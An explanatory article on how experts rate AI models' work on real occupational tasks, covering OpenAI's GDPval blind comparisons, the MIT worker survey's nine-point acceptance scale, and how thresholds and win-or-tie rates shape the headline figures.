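# How experts rate AI output on real occupational tasks, and what the ratings say about its economic usefulness

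## What it means to have experts rate AI work

Expert rating is a way to measure how useful artificial intelligence (AI) is for paid work. Researchers give AI models tasks from real jobs, and people who do those jobs judge whether the results are good enough. The models are mostly large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text and then write, calculate or program in response to written requests. Many can now also produce spreadsheets, slides and other files. Since 2025, several groups have run such studies on hundreds or thousands of tasks.

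An alternative to expert ratings is to wait and measure AI's effect on output, wages and employment. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study in which professionals compare AI and human work without knowing which is which, argues that this takes too long. Electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because rules, habits and procedures had to change first. Adoption rates and growth figures therefore lag behind what a technology can do, and testing the models directly gives earlier evidence. This argument supports measuring capability, but it doesn't show how much of that capability people will use.

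### Exposure, usage and output ratings

Exposure estimates, usage data and output ratings are quite different kinds of figure, but people loosely describe all three as "how much of our work AI can do".

An exposure estimate is a judgement about the description of a task. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had human annotators and GPT-4 read descriptions of job tasks and judge whether access to an LLM, or to software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs, with no loss of quality. A task scores 1 if the LLM alone would save that much time, 0.5 if extra software would be needed, and 0 otherwise. They estimated that about 80% of US workers have jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks are exposed, and that for about 19% at least half are.

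No model attempted any of these tasks for the study, and the totals depend heavily on what software the annotators imagined being available. In the 2024 *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou and colleagues estimate that 1.8% of jobs have more than half their tasks affected by an LLM with a simple interface. The share rises to just over 46% when existing and likely future software is added. The results also depend on who or what does the labelling. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) cite a test in which three newer models applied the same labelling rules to the same tasks. The models agreed on only 57 to 73% of the labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. Eloundou and colleagues warn that technical feasibility does not guarantee higher productivity or automation.

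Usage data record what people do with AI. The best-known series is the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts users' conversations with Anthropic's Claude models by task and purpose. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that explanations made up 17% of the outputs of ordinary Claude conversations, and documents and reports made up 15%. In work conversations, documents and reports were the most common output, at 20%. Personal use accounts for around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends.

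In a separate study of the labour market, Anthropic found that people use AI for far fewer tasks than it could in theory speed up. In computer and mathematical occupations, LLMs could speed up 94% of tasks by this measure, but observed use of Claude covered 33%. Eloundou and colleagues rate authorising drug refills and passing prescription details to pharmacies as fully exposed, for example, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. Anthropic thinks the rating is probably right, and that legal constraints, the need for particular software or a step where a human has to verify the result might keep a feasible task out of the data. Usage data is therefore weak evidence of which tasks AI cannot do. It is also weak evidence of how well AI does the others, since a person who asks for a report may send it, rewrite it or throw it away. Anthropic's report on conversations from November 2025 estimates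 how often Claude succeeds at a task, but the estimate comes from the conversation, and nobody who does the job inspects the result.

In an output rating, someone who knows the occupation judges whether a finished piece of work, the deliverable, is acceptable. The deliverable may be a letter, a budget, a drawing or a program. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes execution, which is producing a first version of something, from evaluation, which is judging whether that version is correct and fit for use. In these terms, an output rating is an evaluation of the AI's execution. This differs from asking workers directly what AI can do. In a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers are informed opinions about AI in general rather than ratings of a particular piece of work.

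Most of the scores that AI companies publish belong to none of these three groups. They come from benchmarks, standard sets of problems that anyone can run a model on to compare it with others. Many benchmarks are built like exams, with multiple-choice questions or math problems and an answer key. Others have the model write code and then run automatic tests on it. Like output ratings, these benchmarks assess a model's actual attempt at a problem. But they depend on answers that a machine can check, and much paid work has no such answer. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that their professional graders often weighed structure, style, format, appearance and relevance as well as correctness.

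### From an occupation to something a model can attempt

To generalize about work, researchers need a list of the tasks people do, and nearly all of them use O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. The department collects the information through continuing surveys of workers, with help from occupation experts in some cases. The current release, O\*NET 31.0, has 18,838 task statements, each belonging to exactly one occupation. O\*NET's *Task Statements* classifies a task as core to its occupation if it reaches 67% on relevance and averages at least 3 out of 5 on importance, and as supplemental otherwise. When the number of tasks differs slightly between studies, it is usually only because the researchers used different releases.

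Expert ratings of AI output cover only the part of work that ends in a text or a file. O\*NET lists 27 tasks for waiters and waitresses, including "Collect payments from customers", "Escort customers to their tables" and "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes". A language model cannot escort customers, and a high score for preparing checks is no evidence about the other 26 tasks. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had a model screen the whole O\*NET list, it classified 43.9% of the tasks as needing a physical body.

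Even the statement about checks is too general to test, because it does not specify a restaurant, an order or a tax rate. Researchers have to turn it into a task instance, one concrete example of the general task. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) is the MIT survey in which workers judge whether a manager would accept an answer without edits. In one of its instances, a restaurant's payment system has gone down at 5:45 p.m., and a party of five wants three separate handwritten checks. Food carries 8% tax and alcohol 10%. Appetizers are half price before six, the manager has given away the nachos, one guest has a $15 gift card, and two of the checks share a $12 plate of calamari.

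One model's answer to this task looked neat but overcharged both checks. The calamari cost $6 at half price, so each check should have included $3 for it. The model put the full $6 on both, which made each total $3.24 too high after tax. The worker who graded the answer noted factual errors. Nobody could have predicted this error from the task statement, and an annotator estimating exposure would have had no reason to try.

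A score on one instance of a task applies to the general task only so far as the instance is typical, because the same task statement can cover very different work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give the example of "Draft written correspondence", which is routine and follows a template for a legal secretary but can carry high stakes for a chief executive. Mertens and colleagues had a model write instances of tasks and asked workers whether these were realistic and representative. In GDPval the professionals began with their own work and matched it to O\*NET tasks afterwards. In both studies the request contained all the information the model needed, whereas a real waiter, for example, would have to remember who ordered which dish.

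### The choices behind every score

In these studies, an expert grader is a person with work experience in the occupation who judges the AI's output. The amount of experience required varies; for the MIT worker survey, it was six months. Graders may give their own opinion, guess what a manager would say, or judge on behalf of a paying customer. In the Remote Labor Index, for example, they judge whether a reasonable client would accept a whole freelance project. Some researchers replace human graders with a language model, called an AI judge, which is faster and much cheaper.

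Graders can rate AI output on an absolute scale or compare it with human work. On an absolute scale, they rate each output by itself, for instance from 1 for "start again" to 9 for "better than most people would manage". In comparative grading, they see the AI's deliverable next to a reference deliverable, which is a human professional's finished work on the same task, and decide which is better or call it a tie. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Comparing two documents is easier than placing one on a scale, because the grader does not need her own idea of "average". However, the result also depends on who wrote the reference.

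Graders can also judge work holistically or with a rubric. A holistic judgement is a single assessment of the whole piece, based on whatever the grader notices. A rubric is a list of criteria written for one task, and the grader marks the output on each of them. Rubrics make the reasons for a score visible and the marking more uniform, but the score leaves out any quality that nobody thought to list.

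Whatever the method, researchers have to decide what score or judgement an output needs to count as good enough to use. This is the acceptance threshold, and the acceptance rate is the share of outputs that reach it. People who cite the acceptance rate usually leave out the threshold.

### Five memos and three pass rates

Suppose an office manager has to tell sixty colleagues that the car park will close for two weeks. An AI model writes the memo five times. Version A gives the wrong reopening date. Version B is accurate but leaves a blank for the contact person's name, which was in the request. Version C is complete and correct, but it is stiff and doesn't give the closing date until the third paragraph. Version D puts the dates at the top and reads like what most office managers would send. Version E does the same and also covers disabled parking, which someone would have asked about. An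 experienced office manager writes her own memo for comparison, and it is about as good as Version E.

| Version | Usable without edits | As good as an average worker's | At least as good as this expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong date | no | no | no |
| B: missing name | no | no | no |
| C: correct but stiff | yes | no | no |
| D: clear | yes | yes | no |
| E: clear and thorough | yes | yes | yes |
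| **Acceptance rate** | **60%** | **40%** | **20%** |

The memos are the same in every column, so a headline writer could accurately report either that AI succeeds at three memos in five or that it fails at four in five. These numbers are invented, but real ratings have a similar spread. Mertens and colleagues collected ratings of answers by 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Workers judged 60% of the answers at least minimally sufficient without edits, 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% better than that.

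Each column looks stricter than the one before, but the third need not be stricter than the second, because it depends on how good the expert's own memo is. If she had been in a hurry and written something as stiff as version C, then C, D and E would all have tied or won, and the win-or-tie rate would have been 60%. If she had also forgotten the contact name, version B might have tied with hers, and the AI would have scored 80% when only 60% of its memos were fit to send. The rate can also understate usability, probably more often when the experts are senior people doing their best work, because a perfectly serviceable memo counts as a failure if it loses to an excellent one. A win-or-tie rate measures relative quality, and inferring usability from it requires a further assumption about the reference deliverables.

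Scoring the memos with a rubric would change the results again. If the rubric had ten one-point criteria, including the reopening date, version A would score nine, possibly more than version C, which may lose points for tone and for burying the closing date. But A's error would upset sixty people's parking plans, while C could be sent as it is. An average rubric score of 90% therefore doesn't mean an acceptance rate of 90%. To convert scores into an acceptance rate, the rubric's writers have to set a pass mark or name the criteria that every acceptable memo must meet.

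## GDPval: comparing AI work blind with a professional's

OpenAI published GDPval, named after gross domestic product, in September 2025. Its main score is the win-or-tie rate, the share of blind comparisons in which professionals in the relevant occupation rated the model's work as good as or better than a human professional's. The best model at the time won or tied just under half of its comparisons. By April 2026 OpenAI was reporting 84.9% for its newest model.

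### Choosing 44 occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP. These range from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%) and together make up about three quarters of the economy. The researchers assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most of its members, which puts private detectives in retail trade and concierges in real estate. Within each sector, they chose the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total earnings. Retail trade has only four on the final list, so there are 44 occupations in all. Their members together earn about $3 trillion a year.

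To identify digital occupations, the researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label each O\*NET task as either manual work or "digital/knowledge work". They weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and kept an occupation if at least 60% of its work was labeled digital. This test is crude because every task must get one of the two labels, even if it involves neither a computer nor physical labor. For counter and rental clerks, who scored 64%, the model labeled answering the telephone as digital and greeting customers as manual. Registered nurses scored 81%, so GDPval includes nursing, but only work that can be delivered as files. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), gives a nursing care plan as an example of the work products.

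The tasks behind the published scores cover 208 (14%) of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted. Each occupation counts equally. For example, general and operations managers together earn $477 billion a year and concierges $1.8 billion, but both occupations have five tasks in the scored set. A GDPval score is therefore an average over occupations, and converting it to a share of wages or hours worked would require a different weighting.

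### Writing the tasks

The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience in their occupation and 14 on average. OpenAI looked for promotions and management responsibility on their CVs, interviewed them, checked their backgrounds and required them to pass a quiz. It accepted about one applicant in ten and paid at least $40 an hour. Most of the professionals lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

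Each writer turned a piece of work from their own career into a request, usually with the files needed to do it, and supplied the finished deliverable. OpenAI's models screened every submission for obvious problems, such as work that would take only five minutes. A generalist then checked it against the project's rules, and someone from the same occupation judged whether it was typical and whether a colleague could complete it with the information given. Another reviewer worked with the writer until the task was good enough. Each task had at least three human reviews, and the average was five.

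GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and calls these the gold subset. All the scores in this section come from comparisons on those 220 tasks. Half of the tasks would take a professional five hours or more, with the shortest taking half an hour and the longest 100 hours.

So much reviewing makes the tasks realistic but unusually clear-cut. Experts rated 89% of the gold tasks as well specified, and the researchers left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software or talking to other people. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers deliberately removed context from the requests.

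The person who wrote each request also produced the reference deliverable. This probably favors the human side, since that person understands the request best. But each task has only one human deliverable, which may not be the best a professional could do.

### A reservations procedure for a golf club

Patwardhan and colleagues print one of the tasks in full on a conference poster. The model has to act as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club's secondary membership, the "hale club", lets new or prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The concierges manage these reservations, and the model has to write a standard operating procedure for doing so.

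The procedure has to be a PDF that includes every step, tool and system involved, with screenshots. It should be easy to follow, professionally branded and usable both on paper and on screen. The whole concierge team will use it as the official reference. The request comes with two Word files, one with the steps of a reservation and the other with the screenshots.

The model therefore has to read both files, match each screenshot to the right step, include everything and lay the result out well, without needing to know how the club takes bookings. A real concierge would probably have had to work out the steps and take the screenshots first, which may well be the harder part of the job.

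The grader receives the request, the two Word files and the unlabelled deliverables. She ranks them, marks each AI version as better than, as good as or worse than the professional's, and writes down her reasons. One comparison took more than an hour on average. The win-or-tie rate counts a loss whether she rejects an AI's procedure because a missing step would lead new staff to enter bookings wrongly or because the professional's version looks slightly better.

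Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. This repetition reduces the effect of lucky attempts and eccentric graders, but not of unusual tasks or weak human deliverables, because the comparisons all draw on the same 220 tasks and human deliverables.

### The first results

Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, came first. Graders judged 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's. In the first version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which contradicts their figure. They corrected this to "just under half" in a later version, and OpenAI also used "just under half" in its announcement.

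GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 39%. OpenAI's older o3 and o4-mini scored 35% and 29%, and GPT-4o, from spring 2024, scored 12.5%. The paper defines these four figures as wins only, but they seem to include ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) later reported 38.8% for GPT-5 with ties and 35.5% without.

Results varied widely by sector. In government, retail and wholesale trade, the strongest models nearly matched the professionals, while in some other sectors every model had a low win rate. Individual occupations varied in the same way.

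Scores also varied by file type and were surprisingly low on plain text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 46% on PDFs, 45% on Excel files and 48% on PowerPoint presentations, but only 14% on plain text. GPT-5 did better on plain text, at 22%. As Patwardhan and colleagues point out, the plain-text tasks come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work, so the effect of the format can't be separated from the effect of the job.

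### Why graders preferred the professional's work

The graders' written reasons are more informative than their scores. Patwardhan and colleagues read the reasons, chose a few broad categories of fault, and had a model sort all the reasons into these and into narrower categories. The table groups the narrower categories and gives each as a share of all of a model's comparisons, including those it won.

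| Fault | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Deliverable missing or in the wrong format | 2.3% | 2.2% | 12.0% | 10.9% |
| Required content or visuals missing | 6.2% | 7.9% | 11.5% | 11.7% |
| Broken formatting or unusable file | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

Factual errors are the rarest or nearly the rarest fault for every model, which may be partly because graders miss some of them. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet is harder to notice than a missing appendix, since it only turns up if someone recalculates it. Still, graders knew the field and spent over an hour on each comparison, so they had a fair chance of finding mistakes.

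Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok stand out for promising files and then not delivering them. The software around the models may partly explain this. The researchers ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' own apps, and they report that the Gemini and Grok apps could produce only plain text documents. They ran OpenAI's models in an environment with web search, a tool for running code and a long list of preinstalled software. A low score for Grok 4 therefore reflects the model together with the app its users had in 2025, and a better app might have raised the score.

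GPT-5's formatting problems were easy to reduce. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. The researchers wrote a general prompt that told it to convert its files to images, inspect them and fix any problems. The share of attempts in which it inspected its files this way rose from 15% to 97%. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer raised the win rate by up to 6 points. GPT-5 could evidently have scored higher than 39%, and two published scores are only comparable if the models had similar tools, instructions and time.

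The faults in the table add up to about 15% of Claude's comparisons and 18% of GPT-5's, but Claude lost 52% of its comparisons and GPT-5 lost 61%. The researchers therefore recorded no specific fault for roughly seven in ten losses. In some of these, they left the label blank because the grader's reasons were unclear. In many of the others, the professional's work was presumably just more detailed, better judged or more pleasant to read. If so, plenty of the losing outputs should have been usable, and a second round of grading supports this.

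### How bad the losing outputs were

Patwardhan and colleagues took a set of GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the professional's and asked other experts from the same occupations how bad they were. The experts had four options:

- **Catastrophic:** harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis, an insult to a customer or a recommendation to commit fraud.
- **Bad:** not fit for use, but not dangerous or offensive.
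- **Acceptable but subpar:** good enough to use, though the human's version was stronger.
- **Not applicable:** the original grader was wrong, and the model's version was better.

The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", at about 48% of the ratings. About 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In the remaining 23% or so, the new expert thought the model should have won.

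These are shares of the losses, so they have to be scaled down to describe all of GPT-5's work. GPT-5 won or tied 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. Outputs that lost and were also unfit for use therefore make up at most about 18% of everything it produced (29% of 61%). The same calculation gives the following figures for the other verdicts.

| Out of 100 GPT-5 deliverables | Approximate number |
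|---|---|
| Won or tied | 39 |
| Lost, but a second expert preferred them | 14 |
| Lost, but acceptable | 29 |
| Lost and not fit for use | 16 |
| Lost and catastrophic | 2 |

GPT-5 lost to professionals 61% of the time, but on these ratings roughly four in five of its deliverables were usable. The usable ones that lost resemble versions C and D of the car-park memo, which an office manager could have sent even though her own was better.

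The 18% is less precise than it looks, however. The examples of "bad" work given to the experts were extreme, such as rambling nonsense and completely irrelevant or incoherent answers. An expert might well have called a tidy report with one wrong total acceptable, assuming that someone would correct the total. The threshold here is therefore looser than "usable without edits". The calculation also assumes that everything that won or tied was fit for use, which is false when both the AI's version and the professional's were poor.

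It would also be wrong to add the 14 reversed verdicts to GPT-5's score, for a win rate of 53%, because the researchers sent only losses back for a second opinion. If they had sent back the wins as well, some experts would surely have preferred the human's version, and the two kinds of reversal would have partly cancelled out. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the 23% reversal rate is about what one would expect from how often their graders disagree.

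The rate of two catastrophic deliverables in a hundred is manageable if a professional reads every draft before it goes out, but terrible if a hospital or a bank sends the drafts out unread.

### Scores for later models

OpenAI has kept publishing win-or-tie rates for new models. The table shows the main ones, with the graders where OpenAI names them.

| Published | Model | Wins or ties | Graders |
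|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-4o | 12.5% | human experts |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% | human experts |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | human experts |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | human experts |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | human experts |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | not stated with the score |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | not stated with the score |
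| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | not stated with the score |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | not stated with the score |

OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's result to "expert human judges". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that the model matched or exceeded industry professionals in 83.0% of comparisons, and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% wins or ties, but neither specifies alongside the score whether people or a model made the comparisons. The rise from 39% to 71% is based on professionals' verdicts, but the further rise to 85% may rest on those of an AI judge that OpenAI has built for GDPval.

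The December 2025 figures also separate clear wins from ties. GPT-5 had 35.5% clear wins and 3.3% ties, while GPT-5.2 Thinking had 49.8% clear wins and 21.1% ties. The win-or-tie rate rose by 32 points between the two models, and 18 points of that increase came from ties. The model's work may have become hard to tell apart in quality from the professional's, or graders may have become readier to declare a tie or had different instructions about when to do so. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.2 Thinking "beats or ties" top professionals in 70.9% of comparisons is accurate, but the model clearly beat them in just under half.

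Ties also raise the score that counts as parity. Patwardhan and colleagues draw a line at 50% on their poster and treat a model with a win-or-tie rate above it as matching the experts, which would be right if ties never happened. But two equally good accountants who tie 20% of the time and split the rest evenly would each have a win-or-tie rate of 60%. GPT-5.2 Thinking tied in 21% of its comparisons, which puts parity at about 60.5%. The model was still well above that, since it won 49.8% of its comparisons and lost 29.1%. For a model with a score in the fifties, though, the difference could decide whether it counts as better or worse than the professionals.

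Some of the improvement comes from changes in the test conditions. GPT-5.2 Thinking had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 had lacked, and OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at a slightly higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.2. These differences hardly matter to someone deciding whether to use the product, because the tools come with it, but they make the series a less reliable measure of how fast the underlying models are improving.

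Small gaps between models' scores deserve little weight. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version for difficult questions, scored 82.3%, lower than the ordinary GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 Pro also scored one point lower than GPT-5.4. Either the Pro versions are no better at this kind of task, or differences of one to three points are mostly noise.

The April 2026 scores already describe older models. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, was running GDPval tasks on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task at its highest setting, while Claude Fable 5.1 needed 60. Turn counts measure how efficiently the models work, so they can't extend the win-or-tie series.

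### Whether the graders could tell

A blind comparison only works if graders can't recognise the AI's work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but left style and content alone, and they acknowledge that graders may have guessed which work was the AI's. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The black squares in GPT-5's PDFs must have been another clue, at least for graders who had already seen a few.

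A comment quoted in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 announcement suggests that guessing did happen. A judge called an output "an exciting and noticeable leap in output quality" and said it seemed to come from "a professional company with staff". The comment reads as if the judge had seen earlier AI outputs and believed this was a newer one, since people don't usually describe a colleague's work this way.

This could push the scores in either direction. A lawyer who is tired of machine-written prose might mark down anything that looks like it, which would make the models' scores too low. Another might be impressed that a machine could do the work and judge it generously. The effect could also be different in 2026 than in 2025, because people have had more time to learn the signs of AI work and form opinions about them. Researchers could test for this by asking each grader which deliverable she thinks the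 AI made and comparing the verdicts of those who guessed right with those of the rest.

The severity re-rating was apparently not blind. Its options refer to "the model completion" and "the human completion", so the experts must have known whose work they were rating. The 18% is too high if they held AI to a stricter standard, and too low if they made allowances for it.

### A developer grading its own models

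OpenAI built the test, recruited and paid the graders, and sells several of the models tested. A competitor's model came first by almost nine points in the September 2025 results, which suggests that OpenAI did not rig the test in its own favor. No author wrote reference deliverables or graded, and the experts' pay did not depend on which model won. Outsiders can also run their own models on the 220 published tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues presented the paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences.

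OpenAI reports that training an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval improved its performance. Such training is legitimate and can make a model more useful, for example by teaching it to check its slides for cut-off text. But it may improve results on clearly specified tasks with all the files attached more than it improves the rest of office work. The gap between a model's GDPval score and its usefulness in an ordinary job would then widen as the score rises. Researchers couldn't detect this from the score alone and would need studies with different tasks and different graders.

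## The MIT worker survey: would a manager accept this without edits?

In the survey by Mertens and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), workers saw only AI answers and judged whether a manager could use each one without edits. GDPval's graders also saw a professional's version of each deliverable. The survey's July 2026 version has 60,845 ratings of answers to 6,648 O\*NET tasks, while GDPval's published scores cover 208. The survey's tasks are usually shorter than GDPval's, though, and every answer is text.

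### How a task got into the survey

The researchers started with all 18,786 tasks in O\*NET 29.2. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, estimate how much time a text-only LLM would save a worker of average skill on each task. They kept the 11,768 tasks (62.6%) with estimated savings above 10%. This threshold is lower than the 50% Eloundou and colleagues used, so the survey includes many tasks that are only partly written work.

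GPT-5 then wrote six instances of each task. Each instance had to describe one situation in about 150 words, at a difficulty suited to an experienced worker, without reading like an exam question. GPT-5 also checked the instances and rejected any that needed more than a text answer, left out necessary information or covered too little of the O\*NET task. It replaced the rejects in up to ten rounds. The researchers dropped 232 tasks that still had too few valid instances, leaving 11,536 tasks.

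In the last check, each worker picked a task from a list for their occupation, read one instance of it, and said whether they understood it and whether it was realistic and representative. If they answered no to any of these, they got another instance.

One instance comes from the O\*NET task "Assign duties to workers, and schedule shifts". The manager of a 150-room hotel needs a roster for a weekend with a wedding, a broken elevator, a late linen delivery and two housekeepers calling out on Saturday. The roster may use at most 760 hours of labor, with no shift longer than ten hours and twelve hours' rest between shifts.

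### Five answers for each worker

The 41 models range from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. They all got the same instructions, including a 700-word limit, and ran on default settings. This makes the comparison fair, but some models could probably have done better with prompts adapted to them, as GPT-5 did in GDPval when it was told to check its files.

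Each worker rated answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. Mertens and colleagues print two of the hotel rosters. The good one lists every shift with its hours and duties, names some of the employees, and gives the correct total of 514 hours. The bad one gives only the number of people on each shift and includes a statement that it meets the labor budget, but no total. Its shifts add up to 402 hours, well within the budget, but a manager would have to work that out herself. It also schedules a runner to make up for the broken elevator, but only on Saturday. The worker who rated it found it confusing and noted missing steps.

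The workers came from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They had to live in the United States, have an approval rating of at least 75% on the site and have worked in the occupation for at least six months, compared with the four years GDPval required.

### The nine-point scale

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives the main question as "Overall, how would a manager view this response?" Workers chose one of nine answers.

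| Score | Group | What the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not useful | Complete rework, starting from scratch |
| 2 | Not useful | Extensive rework; almost everything has to change |
| 3 | Not useful | Substantial rework; most elements have to change |
| 4 | Useful with edits | Major edits |
| 5 | Useful with edits | Moderate edits |
| 6 | Useful with edits | Minor edits |
| 7 | Useful as is | No edits to be minimally sufficient |
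| 8 | Useful as is | No edits to be of average quality |
| 9 | Useful as is | No edits to be of superior quality |

The main acceptance threshold is a score of 7. Mertens and colleagues also report the share of answers that score at least 8, meaning at least average quality, and the share that score 9.

To reach the threshold of 7, an answer must be usable without edits, but it doesn't have to be especially good. Version B of the car-park memo, which lacks only a contact name, would probably get a 6 and be counted as a failure, the same as an unusable answer.

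### What the workers accepted

Workers rated 60.0% of the answers 7 or higher, 49.7% at least 8, and 27.0% a 9. Subtracting these figures gives the share at each score:

| Score | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 9 | 27.0% |
| 8 | 22.7% |
| 7 | 10.3% |
| 1 to 6 | 40.0% |

Workers rated only about one answer in ten as just minimally sufficient. When they accepted an answer, they usually thought it was at least as good as average work, and the most common score among accepted answers was 9.

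Few of the rejected answers were useless. The tenth percentile of the scores is 4, so at most a tenth of the answers fell in the "not useful" group, and at least 30% were useful after some editing. The acceptance rate leaves out that 30%, which would matter to an employer whose staff edit AI drafts anyway. GDPval's second round of grading had a looser threshold, so it probably accepted some answers like these.

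The 60% average includes several models that were small or outdated when the survey began and that nobody would choose for this work today. Model size made only a modest difference. For a task of median length, which takes a person 2 hours and 45 minutes, the researchers' equations imply an acceptance rate of about 64% for models with more than 100 billion parameters and 56% for smaller ones. The best models of late 2025 passed 70% on somewhat shorter tasks.

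The survey didn't include human answers for comparison. If workers had also blindly rated their colleagues' answers to the same tasks, they would surely have rejected some of those too. An AI acceptance rate of 60% would be poor if people reached 95% but good if they reached 65%. The label "average quality" doesn't provide this comparison, because each worker had their own idea of the average. It would be odd if more than a quarter of the answers, from a pool that includes Llama 2, were truly better than normal professional work. Perhaps workers were generous, or perhaps people under time pressure write worse answers than we expect.

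### Legal work at the bottom, repair work at the top

O\*NET sorts occupations into job families. The acceptance rates below use the threshold of 7.

| Job family | Ratings | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 69.0% |
| Construction and extraction | 665 | 68.4% |
| Healthcare support | 1,060 | 68.0% |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 175 | 68.0% |
| Production | 1,425 | 67.9% |
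| Building and grounds cleaning and maintenance | 355 | 66.8% |
| Transportation and material moving | 1,110 | 66.0% |
| Personal care and service | 1,770 | 65.5% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5,235 | 64.9% |
| Protective service | 925 | 64.9% |
| Food preparation and serving | 1,275 | 64.8% |
| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% |
| Sales | 2,965 | 62.6% |
| Community and social service | 2,015 | 61.5% |
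| Education and library | 6,050 | 61.0% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 3,955 | 57.4% |
| Management | 6,510 | 56.0% |
| Business and financial operations | 5,925 | 55.6% |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% |
| Architecture and engineering | 2,725 | 55.1% |
| Life, physical and social science | 3,750 | 54.8% |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% |

The screening removed physical tasks, so what remains of a mechanic's job is mostly explaining, planning and record-keeping. A lawyer's job is largely written to begin with, so the screening kept much more of its difficult work. This probably explains much of why manual occupations score high and office professions score low. The scores don't show that AI is better at repairing boilers than at drafting contracts, because the survey didn't test repairs.

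Mertens and colleagues don't explain why legal work scores five points below science and engineering. Axios, in *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative*, attributes the gap to the need for "precision, judgment and strategic guidance", which is plausible but equally true of engineering. Task length isn't the reason, since workers accepted 68.4% of answers on construction tasks, which would take a person 12.1 hours on average, compared with 10.1 for legal tasks.

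The 700-word limit may have hurt legal answers in particular, because it is tight for a contract or a brief. Legal workers may also be less willing than others to accept a document without edits, since one wrong citation or date can make it useless. If so, the low score partly reflects the profession's standards, and legal workers might reject half of each other's first drafts too, which the survey could have tested by including answers written by people.

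Chance may also explain part of the gap between legal work and installation and repair. The 600 legal ratings come from only about 120 workers. If the ratings were independent, sampling error would be about four points either way, but it is larger because each worker rated five answers. In the March 2026 version, Mertens and colleagues reported acceptance rates of 46.8% for legal work, from 250 ratings, and 72.5% for installation and repair, from 120. As the data grew, the gap shrank from 26 points to 19, and it may shrink further.

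### Guessing what a manager would say

Asking workers whether a manager would accept an answer has an advantage over asking whether they like it, because it directs them to the standard of their workplace rather than their own taste. But the manager is imaginary, and a worker with six months in the job may seldom have seen a real one reject work. Workers also face no consequences for a wrong rating. A waiter who gives a table the wrong check hears about it from the customers, but he would never find out about an error he missed in the survey.

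The acceptance rate would be too high if workers missed errors, and too low if they imagined an unrealistically strict manager. Each answer has only one rating, so the survey can't separate the two effects. Lyu and Thompson, who also worked on the survey, treat the ratings as the opinion of a particular group of workers, not an objective standard.

Seeing five answers together could also have influenced the ratings, because an ordinary answer looks better after a terrible one. The researchers showed the answers in a fixed order for the first 12,640 ratings and randomized the order from February 2026. For a task of median length, their equations imply an acceptance rate of about 59% with the fixed order and 61% with the random one, so the fixed order in the early data hardly affects the overall figure.

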